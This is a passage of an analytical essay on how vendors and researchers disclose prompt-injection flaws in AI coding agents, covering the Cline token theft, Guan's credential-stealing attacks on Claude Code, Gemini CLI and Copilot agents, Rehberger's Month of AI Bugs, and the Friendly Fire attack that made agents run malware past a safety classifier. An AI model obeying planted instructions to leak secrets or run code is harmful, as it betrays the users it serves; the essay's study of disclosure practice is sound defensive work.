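The attacker seems to have copied the wording from Khan. Khan's test copy of the repository was public, and from 2 January anyone could read the issues in which he had tried out different instructions. Several of these issues told the agent to install an invented piece of software, and the attacker's issue of 28 January used the same invented name. The example in Khan's blog post uses a different name. The name shared with the test issues makes it much less likely that the attacker thought of the attack independently.

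| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage agent | Khan, Rizwan |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately | Khan, Rizwan |
| 2 January | Khan tries out instructions on a public copy | Bargury |
| 28 January | A stranger opens a hostile issue on Cline's repository | Bargury |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly releases fail in a suspicious way | Khan |
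| 9 February | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the workflows | Khan, Rizwan |
| 10 February | An anonymous email claims working credentials | Khan |
| 17 February | Someone publishes the altered package | Khan, Rizwan |

The post may still have affected what the attacker did with the token, though no available evidence shows whether it did. The anonymous email arrived the day after publication, and whoever held the credentials may have wanted to prove that Cline had not replaced them all.

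### What Khan and Cline confirm and what Bargury infers

Khan and Cline agree on the flaw, the unanswered report, the fix within half an hour and the token that Cline failed to revoke. Cline's post-mortem came out five days after Bargury's reconstruction but does not mention the issue of 28 January. Rizwan describes how an attacker could have reached the credentials and attributes the altered package to "a third party", but does not date the theft.

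Khan told Bargury that his test repository "was public until recently". Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes a later update in which Khan wrote that "a different actor" had found his proof of concept there and used it to obtain the credentials. Khan knows what he wrote and who could read it, but he too is inferring how the other actor found it. The matching wording supports that inference well.

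The theft probably came one or more days after the stranger opened the issue, which was the first known attempt. Bargury dates the theft of the credentials to the minute the issue was opened, but according to Khan's explanation, an attacker had to wait for the nightly release, which ran at about 2 a.m. UTC. The next scheduled run was about 22 hours after the issue was opened, and the suspicious failures began only on 31 January.

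Bargury is highly confident that the person who opened the issue also published the altered package. This is plausible, since the January attack was aimed at that kind of token. But the account had disappeared by the time he investigated, and he has no direct record of who used the token in February. Someone else could have used the same public test copy or received the token from the original thief. Khan says only that the publisher was "presumably" the person who had exploited the flaw.

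Another question is whether Khan, who used several GitHub accounts for his tests, was the attacker. He denies owning the account that attacked Cline. In *Claude Code transcript* (2026), part of the published log of Bargury's investigation, the AI tool found that Khan and the attacker had used different web addresses to check whether their code had run. By itself, this is weak evidence that they are different people, because one person can easily create several addresses. Khan's conduct is better evidence, since he had spent weeks trying to get Cline to close the flaw.

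Bargury's most speculative conclusion is that the attacker was a bug hunter, someone who looks for vulnerabilities in return for payment. The evidence points more strongly to experience of bug hunting than to good intentions. The day before the attack on Cline, the same account had tried a different technique on a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters to test. The altered Cline package was also harmless compared with what the attacker could have released. But an honest bug hunter had no need to install anything on strangers' computers, because sending Cline proof that the token worked would have been enough. The account's name also imitated one of GitHub's own, which suggests an attempt to avoid notice.

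### Which change would have altered the outcome?

Cline could have prevented the whole sequence by reading its security reports. Khan's report arrived 27 days before the first known attack, and once Cline acted, it removed the workflows in half an hour. Cline's users could not protect themselves during this period because they did not know about the flaw. Rizwan wrote on 24 February that the company was setting up a formal process for handling reports, with deadlines for its responses and active monitoring of its security address.

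By 9 February, it was probably too late to prevent the theft, but Cline could still have prevented the altered release by revoking the right token. Khan's message about the anonymous email gave Cline a second chance. Trying the old token would have shown the team that it still worked. Cline now requires a check on the actual credential whenever it replaces one, and has stopped using long-lived npm tokens, so there is less for a future attacker to steal.

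Khan protected Cline's users from his experiments by testing on a copy, but the copy was public, so anyone who followed his work could see his method. A private copy would have hidden the test issues. He would also have had to keep his test code private, because he had put some of it in a public fork, a linked copy of Cline's repository. These precautions might only have delayed the attack, since Cline's workflow was public, Aikido had described the weakness, and the attacker was already looking for flaws in other projects' workflows. Still, making a copy private takes a researcher very little effort, and in this case even a two-week delay would have pushed the attack past the date of the fix.

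Withholding the working example on 9 February would probably have changed nothing. The attacker had already used similar wording on Cline's repository and very likely had the token. But Khan did not know that the fix would come half an hour later. He had written in the post that he doubted Cline would ever fix the flaw, and if he had been right, his readers would have had ready-made text for attacking a product with millions of users. Other projects were running agents in similar workflows, so the example could also have helped someone attack those.

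He could have published in two steps. A first post could have named the product and the triage workflow, explained what an attacker could steal and advised users to turn off automatic updates. Cline already had the technical details in the private report, so it would have had the same reason to act. He could have published the example text once Cline had removed the workflow. The delay would have stopped only people who could copy the text but not write their own, but it would barely have hindered defenders.

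Khan had a much stronger case for publishing something on 9 February than for publishing the example. An earlier post might have been even better, because Cline could have closed the flaw before 28 January, but none of the standard policies would have had Khan publish that soon without signs of an attack. Waiting for a 90-day deadline would have been worse. Until 9 February, the credentials for the extension stores were also valid, and the anonymous email suggests that the attacker had at least one of them. Khan's post led Cline to replace both. Eight days later, the attacker could reach only the npm package, which had around 90,000 downloads a week, and not the extension that most of Cline's users had installed. The post therefore probably limited the damage, although some accounts blame it for the attack.

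## Three coding agents, paid bounties and no advisories

Cline's developers left their users exposed because nobody dealt with a report. In a case that became public in April 2026, three much larger vendors confirmed the flaws reported to them and paid bounties, but none published an advisory. *Comment And Control* (Guan, 2026) describes an attack pattern that worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Security researcher Aonan Guan found it in Anthropic's product, then tested the other two with researchers from Johns Hopkins University.

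### Strangers' text and a project's credentials

All three agents help developers who keep their code on GitHub. Claude Code Security Review looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Gemini CLI Action responds to issues, and Copilot Agent can write code to resolve them. An agent doing this work has to read text written by strangers. It can also run commands and access credentials, such as the key to the AI company's service and a token for making changes on GitHub.

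Guan planted instructions in text of this kind. The agents found the credentials and published them on GitHub, where he could read them, so he needed no server of his own. With the Anthropic and Google products, as in the Cline attack, a stranger could trigger the agent without any action by the project's members. With Copilot, a member first had to assign the issue to the agent, but GitHub's normal page view hid the planted instructions.

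GitHub had taken more precautions than the other two. Its software withheld credentials from the commands the agent ran, scanned the agent's work for anything that looked like a credential, and blocked connections to unapproved addresses. Guan got past all three precautions. The block on connections was unlikely to stop him because Copilot has to send its finished work to GitHub, where he collected the credentials.

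Guan argued that the injected text "is context that the agent is designed to process", so filtering it out would also stop the agent from doing its job. He recommended giving each agent only the tools and credentials that its task requires. An agent that summarises issues, for example, does not need permission to change the project. Without that permission, it might still follow an attacker's instructions, but the attacker could do much less with it.

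Some projects that used these agents were not exposed, because GitHub by default withholds a project's secrets when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the code. Some projects override that setting, but Guan did not estimate how many.

### What the vendors paid and said

According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal more sensitive data, such as access tokens, and he showed that it could. In November the company paid him $100. It also raised the flaw's score from 9.3 to 9.4 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 on which 9 or above is critical.

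GitHub first closed the Copilot report, calling it "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk". Guan replied with evidence from GitHub's code that the company had tried to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026.

Google paid $1,337. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* calls the amount undisclosed, but Guan gives it in his own post, and Lyons and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* repeat it.

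When Guan published on 15 April, none of the three companies had assigned a CVE or issued an advisory. None of them answered Lyons's questions about the case, so they came closest to explaining why in their replies to Guan. Anthropic told him that its action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". In its final reply, GitHub described "a previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further. Guan quotes no explanation from Google.

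These replies explain how two of the companies classified the problem, but they are poor reasons for not warning users. If GitHub already knew about the limitation, it could have warned users before Guan wrote to it. Anthropic's reply is hard to reconcile with its own score of 9.4. A flaw that lets a stranger steal a project's credentials meets the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability.

Anthropic did add a warning to the product's documentation that the action should "only be used to review trusted PRs", and advised developers to require a maintainer's approval before any workflow runs for an outside contributor. This was good advice, since a maintainer who checks each pull request first might notice the attack. But developers who had installed the action before November had little reason to read the documentation again.

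### Users on pinned versions

Guan was particularly worried about developers who pin a version, which means configuring a workflow to keep using one release until someone changes the setting. Pinning keeps out a tampered new release like the one in the Cline attack, but it also keeps out security fixes. Guan told Lyons he was certain that some users were pinned to a vulnerable version. "If they don't publish an advisory, those users may never know they are vulnerable," he said.

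Security tools would not have warned them either, because, as The Next Web points out, vulnerability scanners can't flag a problem that has no CVE. A company that pins its software and scans it every night could have run the vulnerable action for months without an alert.

Perhaps GitHub published no advisory because Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's infrastructure, so users have nothing to update. That does not explain why Anthropic and Google published none, because developers add those companies' products to their own workflows and can choose the version. Even Copilot's users could have acted on a warning. They could have checked, as Guan suggests, whether any issue already assigned to the agent contained hidden text, and replaced their project's credentials if they found some.

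The latest versions were not safe either. Anthropic's fix blocked only one command, and Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack still worked in principle with different wording, although he had not attempted a full bypass. Google had added protective instructions to Gemini's prompt but left the agent with the same tools. An advisory that only told people to update would have been of limited help, because they also needed to know which settings exposed them.

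Guan's own post increased the risk to users on old versions. He published at the payload level, with the text of his attacks and a public demonstration repository. He had waited about six months after reporting to Anthropic, longer than any of the standard embargoes, and a capable attacker could have worked out similar wording from a description. But Anthropic's fix blocked his exact text only for people who had installed it, and the text probably still worked on the pinned versions that worried him. He could have left it out and still published the method and the advice on settings, and defenders would have lost little.

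### Google's advisory for Gemini CLI

On 24 April, nine days after Guan's post, Google published an advisory about Gemini CLI with a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, reproduces the advisory. It credits Elad Meged of Novee Security and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, and does not mention Guan.

The advisory covers two problems. When Gemini CLI ran in an automated workflow, it trusted the settings in the project folder, even if they came from a stranger's pull request. In one mode it also ignored the developer's list of permitted commands, so it could run any command even if the developer had allowed only a single harmless one. Google warned that an attacker could exploit the second problem through prompt injection, which makes it the closer of the two to Guan's finding.

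This advisory contains what Guan had wanted from the vendors. In it, Google lists the affected versions, urges people who pin a version to upgrade, tells everyone to review their workflows, and warns that the update will break some of them. Google may have written it for that last reason, since developers whose workflows stopped would have wanted to know why. In response to Guan's report, the company had changed only the agent's prompt, so its customers had nothing to adjust.

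MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) is the official record of CVE-2026-12537, which Google's cloud division published on 24 June, two months after the April advisory. It links to that advisory but describes only the problem with the project folder, so anyone who read only the CVE record would not have learned that Gemini CLI had ignored the limits on commands.

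Sources also disagree on whether the flaw merits the maximum score. Google's advisory gives 10.0 under version 3.1 of the scoring system, and the CVE record gives 10 under version 4.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists 10 under version 4.0 but only 7.8 under version 3. No attacks through the flaw are known. CISA recorded no exploitation in June, and *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from the tracking service OffSeq, had recorded none by 15 November.

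*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged first discussed his findings publicly in late July and presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August. Gemini CLI's users therefore had about three months to act on the advisory before the details came out, while Guan's readers got the details without an advisory.

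### Does paying for each finding hide the larger problem?

Meged had also been reporting flaws in Claude Code Action, another Anthropic product, which runs Claude in GitHub workflows. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he said that he had tested the vendors' own repositories in their default configurations, and that Anthropic's had leaked secrets. Anthropic fixed each flaw and paid him for it. From each fix he learned where the company now drew the line between safe and unsafe, and so where to look next. By the last round, he was recovering secrets with a method that still worked after all the earlier fixes.

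He argued that paying for one bypass at a time sends a "perverse signal", because the vendor treats the matter as closed while the underlying exposure remains. Meged builds AI agents for automated security testing, so he has a commercial interest in arguing that vendors' fixes are not enough. But he also said that Anthropic was right to pay, that it had treated him well and that its fixes were not lazy.

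Public records offer some support for his account. Claude Code can fetch pages from certain trusted websites without asking the user. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an address resembling a trusted one could pass the check for these websites, a flaw that OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) lists with a score of 7.1. In June it disclosed another flaw, which OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists with a score of 6.0. The trusted websites included Hugging Face, where anyone can upload files, so Claude Code could also fetch an attacker's pages there without asking.

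Both flaws come from deciding in advance that a website is safe and then trusting whatever appears to come from it. The June record covers versions back to 0.2.54, so the second flaw probably already existed when Anthropic fixed the first. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes a very similar Hugging Face flaw among Novee's findings.

Other teams kept finding weaknesses in the same products. On 12 February, the security company Tenable told Anthropic that an outsider could use Claude Code Action to run commands with access to all of a workflow's secrets (*TRA-2026-27*, 2026). In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that the action could expose secrets when it processed untrusted content from GitHub. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had a related weakness in its newer Agentic Workflows. Levi's *GitLost* explains how a stranger could extract data from an organisation's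 private repositories by posting an issue in its public one.

Meged is therefore probably right that these were not isolated bugs, but the payments may not be to blame. Google also pays for individual findings, and in its April advisory it thanks Meged and Lisichkin for reporting through its reward programme. It still responded by changing what Gemini CLI trusts by default, a much deeper repair than the extra instructions it had added after Guan's report. Such a repair seems to depend on a vendor's engineers looking for a common cause, and a series of paid reports gives them more evidence.

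Even Google's fix was only partial. Meged praised the company for calling it an "Update to the Trust Model", since that name at least identifies a design problem. His own standard is that software should recheck whether something is safe each time another part of the system uses it. Gemini CLI now takes a step in that direction by enforcing the developer's list of commands when the agent tries to run one. But developers still have to decide which folders to trust and how much access to give an agent that reads strangers' text.

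More seriously, outsiders can't see the pattern when a vendor closes reports one by one. Meged has not said how many times Anthropic paid him, and the company has not published a list. A vendor could still pay for each finding but keep a public notice open until it has changed the design. Developers would then know that more fixes were likely.

### What vendors have to publish

Under coordinated disclosure, researchers wait a set time before publishing. In return, they can usually expect a fix and sometimes a payment, but the vendor has much less obligation to tell its users about the flaw.

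Guan reported to Anthropic and GitHub through HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounty programmes for companies. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a researcher can ask to make a report public, and the company can refuse. If the company ignores the request for 180 days despite regular reminders, the researcher may publish, unless the programme's own policy forbids it. This exception would not help users when a company answers promptly, pays the bounty and refuses to make the report public.

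Google goes further and promises to issue a CVE "on request" for any valid vulnerability within its scope, and to publish the details. Guan's post does not mention a request. Google's new practice of publishing reports would not cover one like Guan's, because the $1,337 bounty is below the $10,000 minimum.

Vendors did not reserve advisories for the most serious flaws either:

| Finding | CVSS score | What the vendor told users |
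|---|---|---|
| Guan, Claude Code Security Review | 9.4 | Warning in the documentation |
| Guan, Gemini CLI Action | Not published | No advisory or CVE by 15 April |
| Guan, Copilot Agent | Not published | No advisory or CVE by 15 April |
| Imitation of a trusted address, Claude Code | 7.1 | Advisory and CVE |
| Trusted site open to uploads, Claude Code | 6.0 | Advisory and CVE |
| Meged and Lisichkin, Gemini CLI | 10.0 | Advisory, then a CVE two months later |

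Anthropic published advisories for flaws that scored 7.1 and 6.0 but not for one that it had itself scored at 9.4. The flaws with advisories all had an identifiable mistake in the code and a version that corrected it. Anthropic's notice for the February flaw, reproduced in GitLab (2026), advises people who update manually to install the latest version. Anthropic could not honestly have promised Guan's readers that a new version would solve the problem. This may be why it chose the documentation over an advisory, but users need a warning even more when no update will fully protect them.

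The Next Web blames the absence of advisories on the lack of an established framework for disclosing vulnerabilities in AI agents. Google's April advisory, which combines a version number with advice on settings, suggests that the existing advisory format works well enough. A vendor without a complete fix could publish the advice alone.

As a reasonable minimum, the vendor would publish a notice by the date the researcher is free to publish. The notice would name the product, describe which settings expose a project and explain what to change. Attackers would learn little from it because it would not need to include any attack text. Anthropic had already disclosed the general weakness in its documentation, so repeating those two sentences in an advisory would have added almost no risk.

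Vendors could object that a notice for every successful prompt injection would bury the important ones, which is a fair concern for products where an attack only produces a strange answer. The objection is less convincing when the vendor has confirmed that a stranger can steal credentials and many projects may be affected. SC Media reports that Novee found more than 100 public repositories with configurations similar to the ones it had attacked.

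When a vendor publishes nothing, researchers can write an advisory themselves, as Tenable did for Claude Code Action. This puts the facts on record but mainly reaches people who already follow security news. A developer who pinned a version a year ago and forgot about it is more likely to notice a message from the vendor.

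## Publishing demonstrations of a weakness that no patch removes

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a fix is coming. If nobody knows how to repair a flaw, keeping it secret may still delay attackers, but it prevents users from protecting themselves. Prompt injection has posed this problem since 2022, when a small company reported it to OpenAI and delayed publishing it.

### Preamble's private report

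On 3 May 2022, the AI security company Preamble told OpenAI that injected text could divert GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, from the task a developer had given it. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and ideas for reducing the risk on 19 May. It published the report on 22 September.

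By then the weakness was public. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, Selvi (2022) writes that it stayed under embargo until Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter that September. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) discussed Goodside's examples on 12 September, 132 days after Preamble's first email. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to stop several older kinds of attack on software but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

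Twitter users soon tried the technique on an automated account that ran on GPT-3 and posted about remote jobs. An Ars Technica article listed in the AI Incident Database describes them as pranksters, and they seem to have done little damage. But if somebody had published a warning in May, the owner could have limited which messages the account responded to.

Preamble had good reason to write to OpenAI first, since in May 2022 nobody could be sure that the problem had no solution. Its reason for staying silent weakened as months passed without a solution. The embargo lasted longer than any standard disclosure deadline, and meanwhile developers built products on GPT-3 without knowing about a weakness that remains unsolved in 2026.

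### Bargury's case for sharing prompt injections

Michael Bargury, who later investigated the Cline attack, responded to this problem in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, published in April 2025. He argued that researchers should stop treating each successful prompt injection as a vulnerability.

He began with how security teams at rival companies help each other. No company can discover every threat alone, so rivals share malware samples through services such as VirusTotal and vulnerabilities through the CVE system. When prompt injection appeared, vendors extended their existing programmes to cover it and asked for private reports. This implied that a researcher who publicly shared a successful prompt was acting irresponsibly.

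Bargury objected that blocking a prompt does not remove the weakness. Another prompt will work, and researchers often find it the same day. Users who hear that the vendor has "fixed" the problem may trust the product more than they should.

He also argued that the risk comes from a design choice. An attacker who takes control of an agent can do anything the agent can do for its user, so a vendor that makes an agent more powerful also makes an attack more powerful. Organisations that buy agents need to know how much risk the vendor has accepted on their behalf. A public demonstration shows them that risk and puts pressure on vendors that might otherwise keep adding capabilities.

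Bargury proposed treating prompt injections like malware. When new malware appears, defenders publish a way to recognise it as soon as possible. They don't privately report each new piece to Microsoft or Apple as an operating system vulnerability, or claim to have fixed malware because they blocked one file. Bargury would keep private disclosure for flaws in an agent's architecture, because a vendor can introduce those unknowingly and then correct them.

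Sharing a new prompt injection differs from sharing malware in two ways. Defenders usually share malware that criminals already use, but attackers may not know about a researcher's new prompt. Defenders can also share a malicious file's hash without sharing the file itself. A hash of a prompt would be nearly useless, because changing one word of the prompt changes the hash. To help others recognise a prompt injection, a researcher has to share the text or describe how it works, and either can help attackers.

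If Bargury is right that a replacement soon turns up, publishing one prompt adds little risk, but this depends on the product. In the 2026 competition described earlier, participants needed about 200 attempts per success against Claude Opus 4.5, so a working prompt for that model would have saved an attacker some effort. A prompt for one of the weaker models would have saved much less.

### The Month of AI Bugs

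Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, spent much of 2025 testing AI agents, mostly coding agents, and reporting what he found to their vendors. In August he published the results almost daily on his blog, Embrace The Red. The blog's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, 27 of them about 15 named products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google's coding agent Jules.

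Every vendor whose coding agent he reviewed had received a private report first, according to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025). Some fixed the flaws within days, while others ignored him for months or stopped replying. Rehberger gave no total for how many flaws were still open when he published, but his posts and Rehberger (2025), in *Agentic ProbLLMs*, the slides for a talk that December, give the history of several:

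| Product | Reported | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 26 May 2025 | Fixed on 6 June, with a CVE |
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 July 2025 | Fixed on 17 July, with an advisory on 7 October but no CVE |
| GitHub Copilot | Date not given | Fixed on 12 August, the day of the post, with a CVE |
| Amp Code | Date not given | Fixed the flaws described in three posts |
| Devin | 6 April 2025 | Acknowledged the report, then left questions about a fix unanswered |
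| Google Jules | February 2024, for an earlier Google product | Had not addressed hidden instructions in the underlying models by December 2025 |

Rehberger published flaws that vendors had not fixed within 90 or 120 days. Cognition, for example, had 122 days before the first post about its product, Devin. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* reports that Cognition also did not answer his questions about coordinating the disclosure. Several posts explained that he published "to ensure users can take steps to protect themselves and make informed risk decisions" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The Summer of Johann*).

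Rehberger's second reason, given on the project's website, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), is to make unresponsive vendors accountable. The deadline is therefore useful even when the vendor can't remove the underlying weakness, because it limits how long the vendor can keep users uninformed while deciding whether to act.

Rehberger's practice matches part of Bargury's proposal, since he published demonstrations of a weakness he did not expect vendors to eliminate. But he told vendors about specific flaws before publishing them. Anthropic took 11 days to fix the flaw in Claude Code, and Amazon took 12 days to fix the one in Amazon Q. If he had published immediately, attackers could have used his work against each product until it was fixed.

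Secrecy might not have lasted, however. Rehberger credits two other researchers with reporting the same Copilot flaw to Microsoft, and Willison notes that someone else had independently reported a flaw in one of Anthropic's tools. These cases match open-source maintainers' complaints about duplicate reports and are another reason to keep embargoes short.

Many of the posts included the text of working injections. A vendor's fix did not make this text safe to publish, because, as Rehberger pointed out, the same injection often works on several agents. Willison mentions that an attack on the open-source agent OpenHands was one Rehberger had used against Anthropic's computer-using agent in October 2024. A researcher therefore needs to check whether a payload still works on products other than the one named in the post.

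Rehberger took more care over AgentHopper, the demonstration virus in his last post. It could spread between coding agents through source code, using different flaws in Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q and Kiro. He made it ask for approval before spreading and allowed only certain addresses to download it, built-in limits of a kind that NYU's ransomware prototype lacked.

### Friendly Fire

In July 2026, the AI Now Institute published *Double Agents*, which combines a technical report by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf with a policy brief. It demonstrates an attack the researchers named Friendly Fire, and is intended for governments as well as users. The attack targets coding agents while they check other people's software for security problems.

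Milanov and Khlaaf imagined an attacker who had tampered with an open-source library. They made their own copy of geopy, which looks up map coordinates, and added files that presented a harmful program as part of a routine security check. They asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to test the library's security. The agents ran the program, which gave the imagined attacker control of a process on the user's machine.

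The demonstration used a hypothetical attacker against ordinary installations of products in use. The threat was also realistic. The AI Now Institute report cites recent cases of attackers tampering with open-source projects, and one in which a library's own maintainer added a hidden instruction telling coding agents to delete code. Claude Code caught that instruction, which was cruder than Friendly Fire, but some other agents did not. Nobody is known to have used Friendly Fire in an attack.

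The user must first turn on a mode that lets the agent approve some of its own commands. In this mode, another AI system judges whether each command is safe and asks the user only about those it considers risky. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* calls the modes "default", but The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) explains users must opt in.

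Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some runs, the newer Claude models detected that the added files did not belong or did not match each other, but ran the program anyway. The researchers repeated the attack "numerous times" on these models but gave no success rate, so the report shows that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds.

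Milanov and Khlaaf published the files and instructions needed to reproduce the demonstration, but replaced the harmful program with a harmless one. AI companies and researchers can ask for the original. They also withheld anything that would help automate the attack or adapt it to other systems. These precautions protect anyone who runs the published copy by mistake, but offer less protection against a capable attacker, who probably already has a harmful program and lacks a way to get the agent to run it. The report includes the text that persuaded the agents, so in this respect it discloses the payload.

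The researchers considered the attack outside the scope of Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies, but they contacted both companies anyway and offered to help verify it. Their report gives no date for this contact, so it is unclear how much notice the companies had, and it mentions no reply. Neither company answered ITPro's request for comment before its article appeared.

Milanov and Khlaaf said they put disclosure ahead of further experiments so that users could protect themselves quickly. That is a good reason to publish a warning, since users could turn off the mode that day, but a weaker reason to publish the exact text at the same time. They could have published the warning first and the text a few weeks later, as Khan could have done with Cline, to give the companies a chance to make their safety checks recognise the attack.

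The weakness was still present in August. *Auto Mode ran the malware, then blocked the cleanup* (Churchill, 2026) describes a test in which Rehberger asked Claude Code to summarise a malicious website. The agent ran the attacker's code in up to eight of ten attempts, and the safety check then blocked the agent when it tried to stop that code. Anthropic says the check blocks about 89% of dangerous commands. Both figures can be true, because a check that stops most dangerous commands can still fail repeatedly against an attack designed to get past it.

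### What vendors can still fix

The argument for immediate publication does not always hold, because a vendor can often prevent a particular prompt injection from leading to harm even if no vendor can stop every injection.

PleaseFix is a good example, partly because Zenity, where Bargury is chief technology officer, found it. Zenity's researchers attacked Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* describes two attacks. In one, a user asked the browser's agent to do something routine, such as accept a calendar invitation, and hidden instructions made it send the user's local files to an attacker while still giving the user the expected answer. In the other, the agent misused its access to a password manager.

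Zenity reported the problem privately, and Perplexity fixed how the browser carried out the agent's actions before Zenity published. Bargury still called the problem "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems". The fix closed the route that these attacks used, but hostile text can probably still mislead the agent. Zenity's private report was also consistent with Bargury's 2025 proposal, which reserved private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture.

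Other repairs have been equally practical. CyberScoop reports that Cursor released a patch one day after researchers at AimLabs told it how a single injection could let an attacker run commands on a developer's machine. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's browser assistant, which accepted a click without checking whether the user had made it. A malicious browser extension could forge the click and have the assistant read private mail. Checking that the user made the click requires no progress on prompt injection.

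Programmers have made memory errors in conventional software for decades, and no patch will remove the whole class, but researchers still report each error privately because a vendor can correct it. By the same reasoning, the lack of a general fix for prompt injection doesn't excuse a researcher from reporting a particular attack on an agent.

The comparison works only when the repair closes a route of attack however the attacker words the injection, as a confirmation step does. An embargo is useful while the vendor builds that kind of repair, but it does much less for users if the vendor is only training a filter to recognise one more prompt.

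Blocking attack routes one at a time can take several rounds, as Anthropic's successive patches to its GitHub workflow showed. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released mitigations for attacks on their coding agents, but warns that organisations with similar default settings may still be exposed. Each patch still makes an attacker do more work, and users lose some of that protection if a researcher publishes the attack before the vendor has had a chance to respond.

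### What counts as the vulnerability?

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "vulnerability" for different problems. Bargury sees the lasting problem as models' inability to reliably separate instructions from other text, which a successful prompt only demonstrates. The problem Perplexity could repair was in the browser. Someone asking whether "the vulnerability" has been fixed could therefore get opposite answers about the same product.

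Vendors can cite a general weakness that no patch removes to avoid making a narrower repair. Rehberger reported his 2024 attack on Anthropic's computer-using agent to the company, which closed the report because a disclaimer already warned users about the risk. The disclaimer may have been accurate about prompt injection in general, but whether the product should be able to download and run a stranger's program is a separate question.

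A vendor may also leave a fixable flaw in place. Rehberger told Google in February 2024 that its models followed instructions hidden in invisible characters. By December 2025, he reported, the company had not addressed this in the models, so every application built on them had the same problem. Amp Code had meanwhile fixed an invisible-instruction flaw in its own product. The lack of a general solution to prompt injection was not an adequate reason for Google to leave the work to application developers, though it may have had other reasons.

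In other cases, a fix may have drawbacks that the vendor is unwilling to accept. Willison thought that fixing most of the flaws still open in August 2025 would have made the tools much less useful. He called some of these systems "insecure as designed". A longer embargo would not help users of such a product, because the vendor already understands the flaw and has chosen to accept it. Users need to know about the flaw to decide whether they accept it too.

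Disclosure policies often give little guidance on these distinctions. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established policy. In the AI Now case, the researchers judged that the two large companies' policies did not cover an attack on their coding agents. A researcher with no clear place to report a problem is more likely to see publication as the only option.

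Milanov and Khlaaf argue that no change to the models can remove the weakness and that current safeguards will fail. Their result partly supports the first claim, because one attack worked on four models from two companies. But results from four models released within a short period cannot establish what future models will be able to do. The researchers also explain how an attacker might escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach, but they did not test that step.

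In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the security company Polygraf AI agreed with the researchers that a model update would not solve the problem, but disputed their conclusion. He blamed the common practice of giving one agent untrusted text, the ability to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only an AI safety check in between. Separating them, he argued, would limit the damage while still letting defenders use AI.

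### Can users act on a warning?

Publishing an unfixed flaw is easier to justify when users can protect themselves from it. People who use Claude Code or Codex can turn off the mode that Friendly Fire needs, or keep the agent away from code they do not trust. Milanov and Khlaaf recommend against giving untrusted material to any agent that can run arbitrary commands or reach critical systems. In a policy brief, the AI Now Institute advises organisations not to use AI agents at all in sensitive areas such as cyber defence.

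This advice is clear but hard to follow because, as The Hacker News points out, many teams bought these tools specifically to check other people's code. A small company without security staff might reasonably think that an imperfect agent will find more problems than it causes. Friendly Fire gives such a company a reason to compare the two risks, but not the numbers to do so.

There are less drastic options. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body for companies that develop advanced models, recommends limits that an agent cannot override even if it is misled. For example, an organisation can prevent any one agent from having all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. The Forum acknowledges that this makes agents less useful. A company could also run a code-checking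 agent on a separate machine with no stored passwords and no internet access. Sandboxes have flaws, as Milanov and Khlaaf point out, but an attacker would need to exploit one as well as carry out a successful injection.

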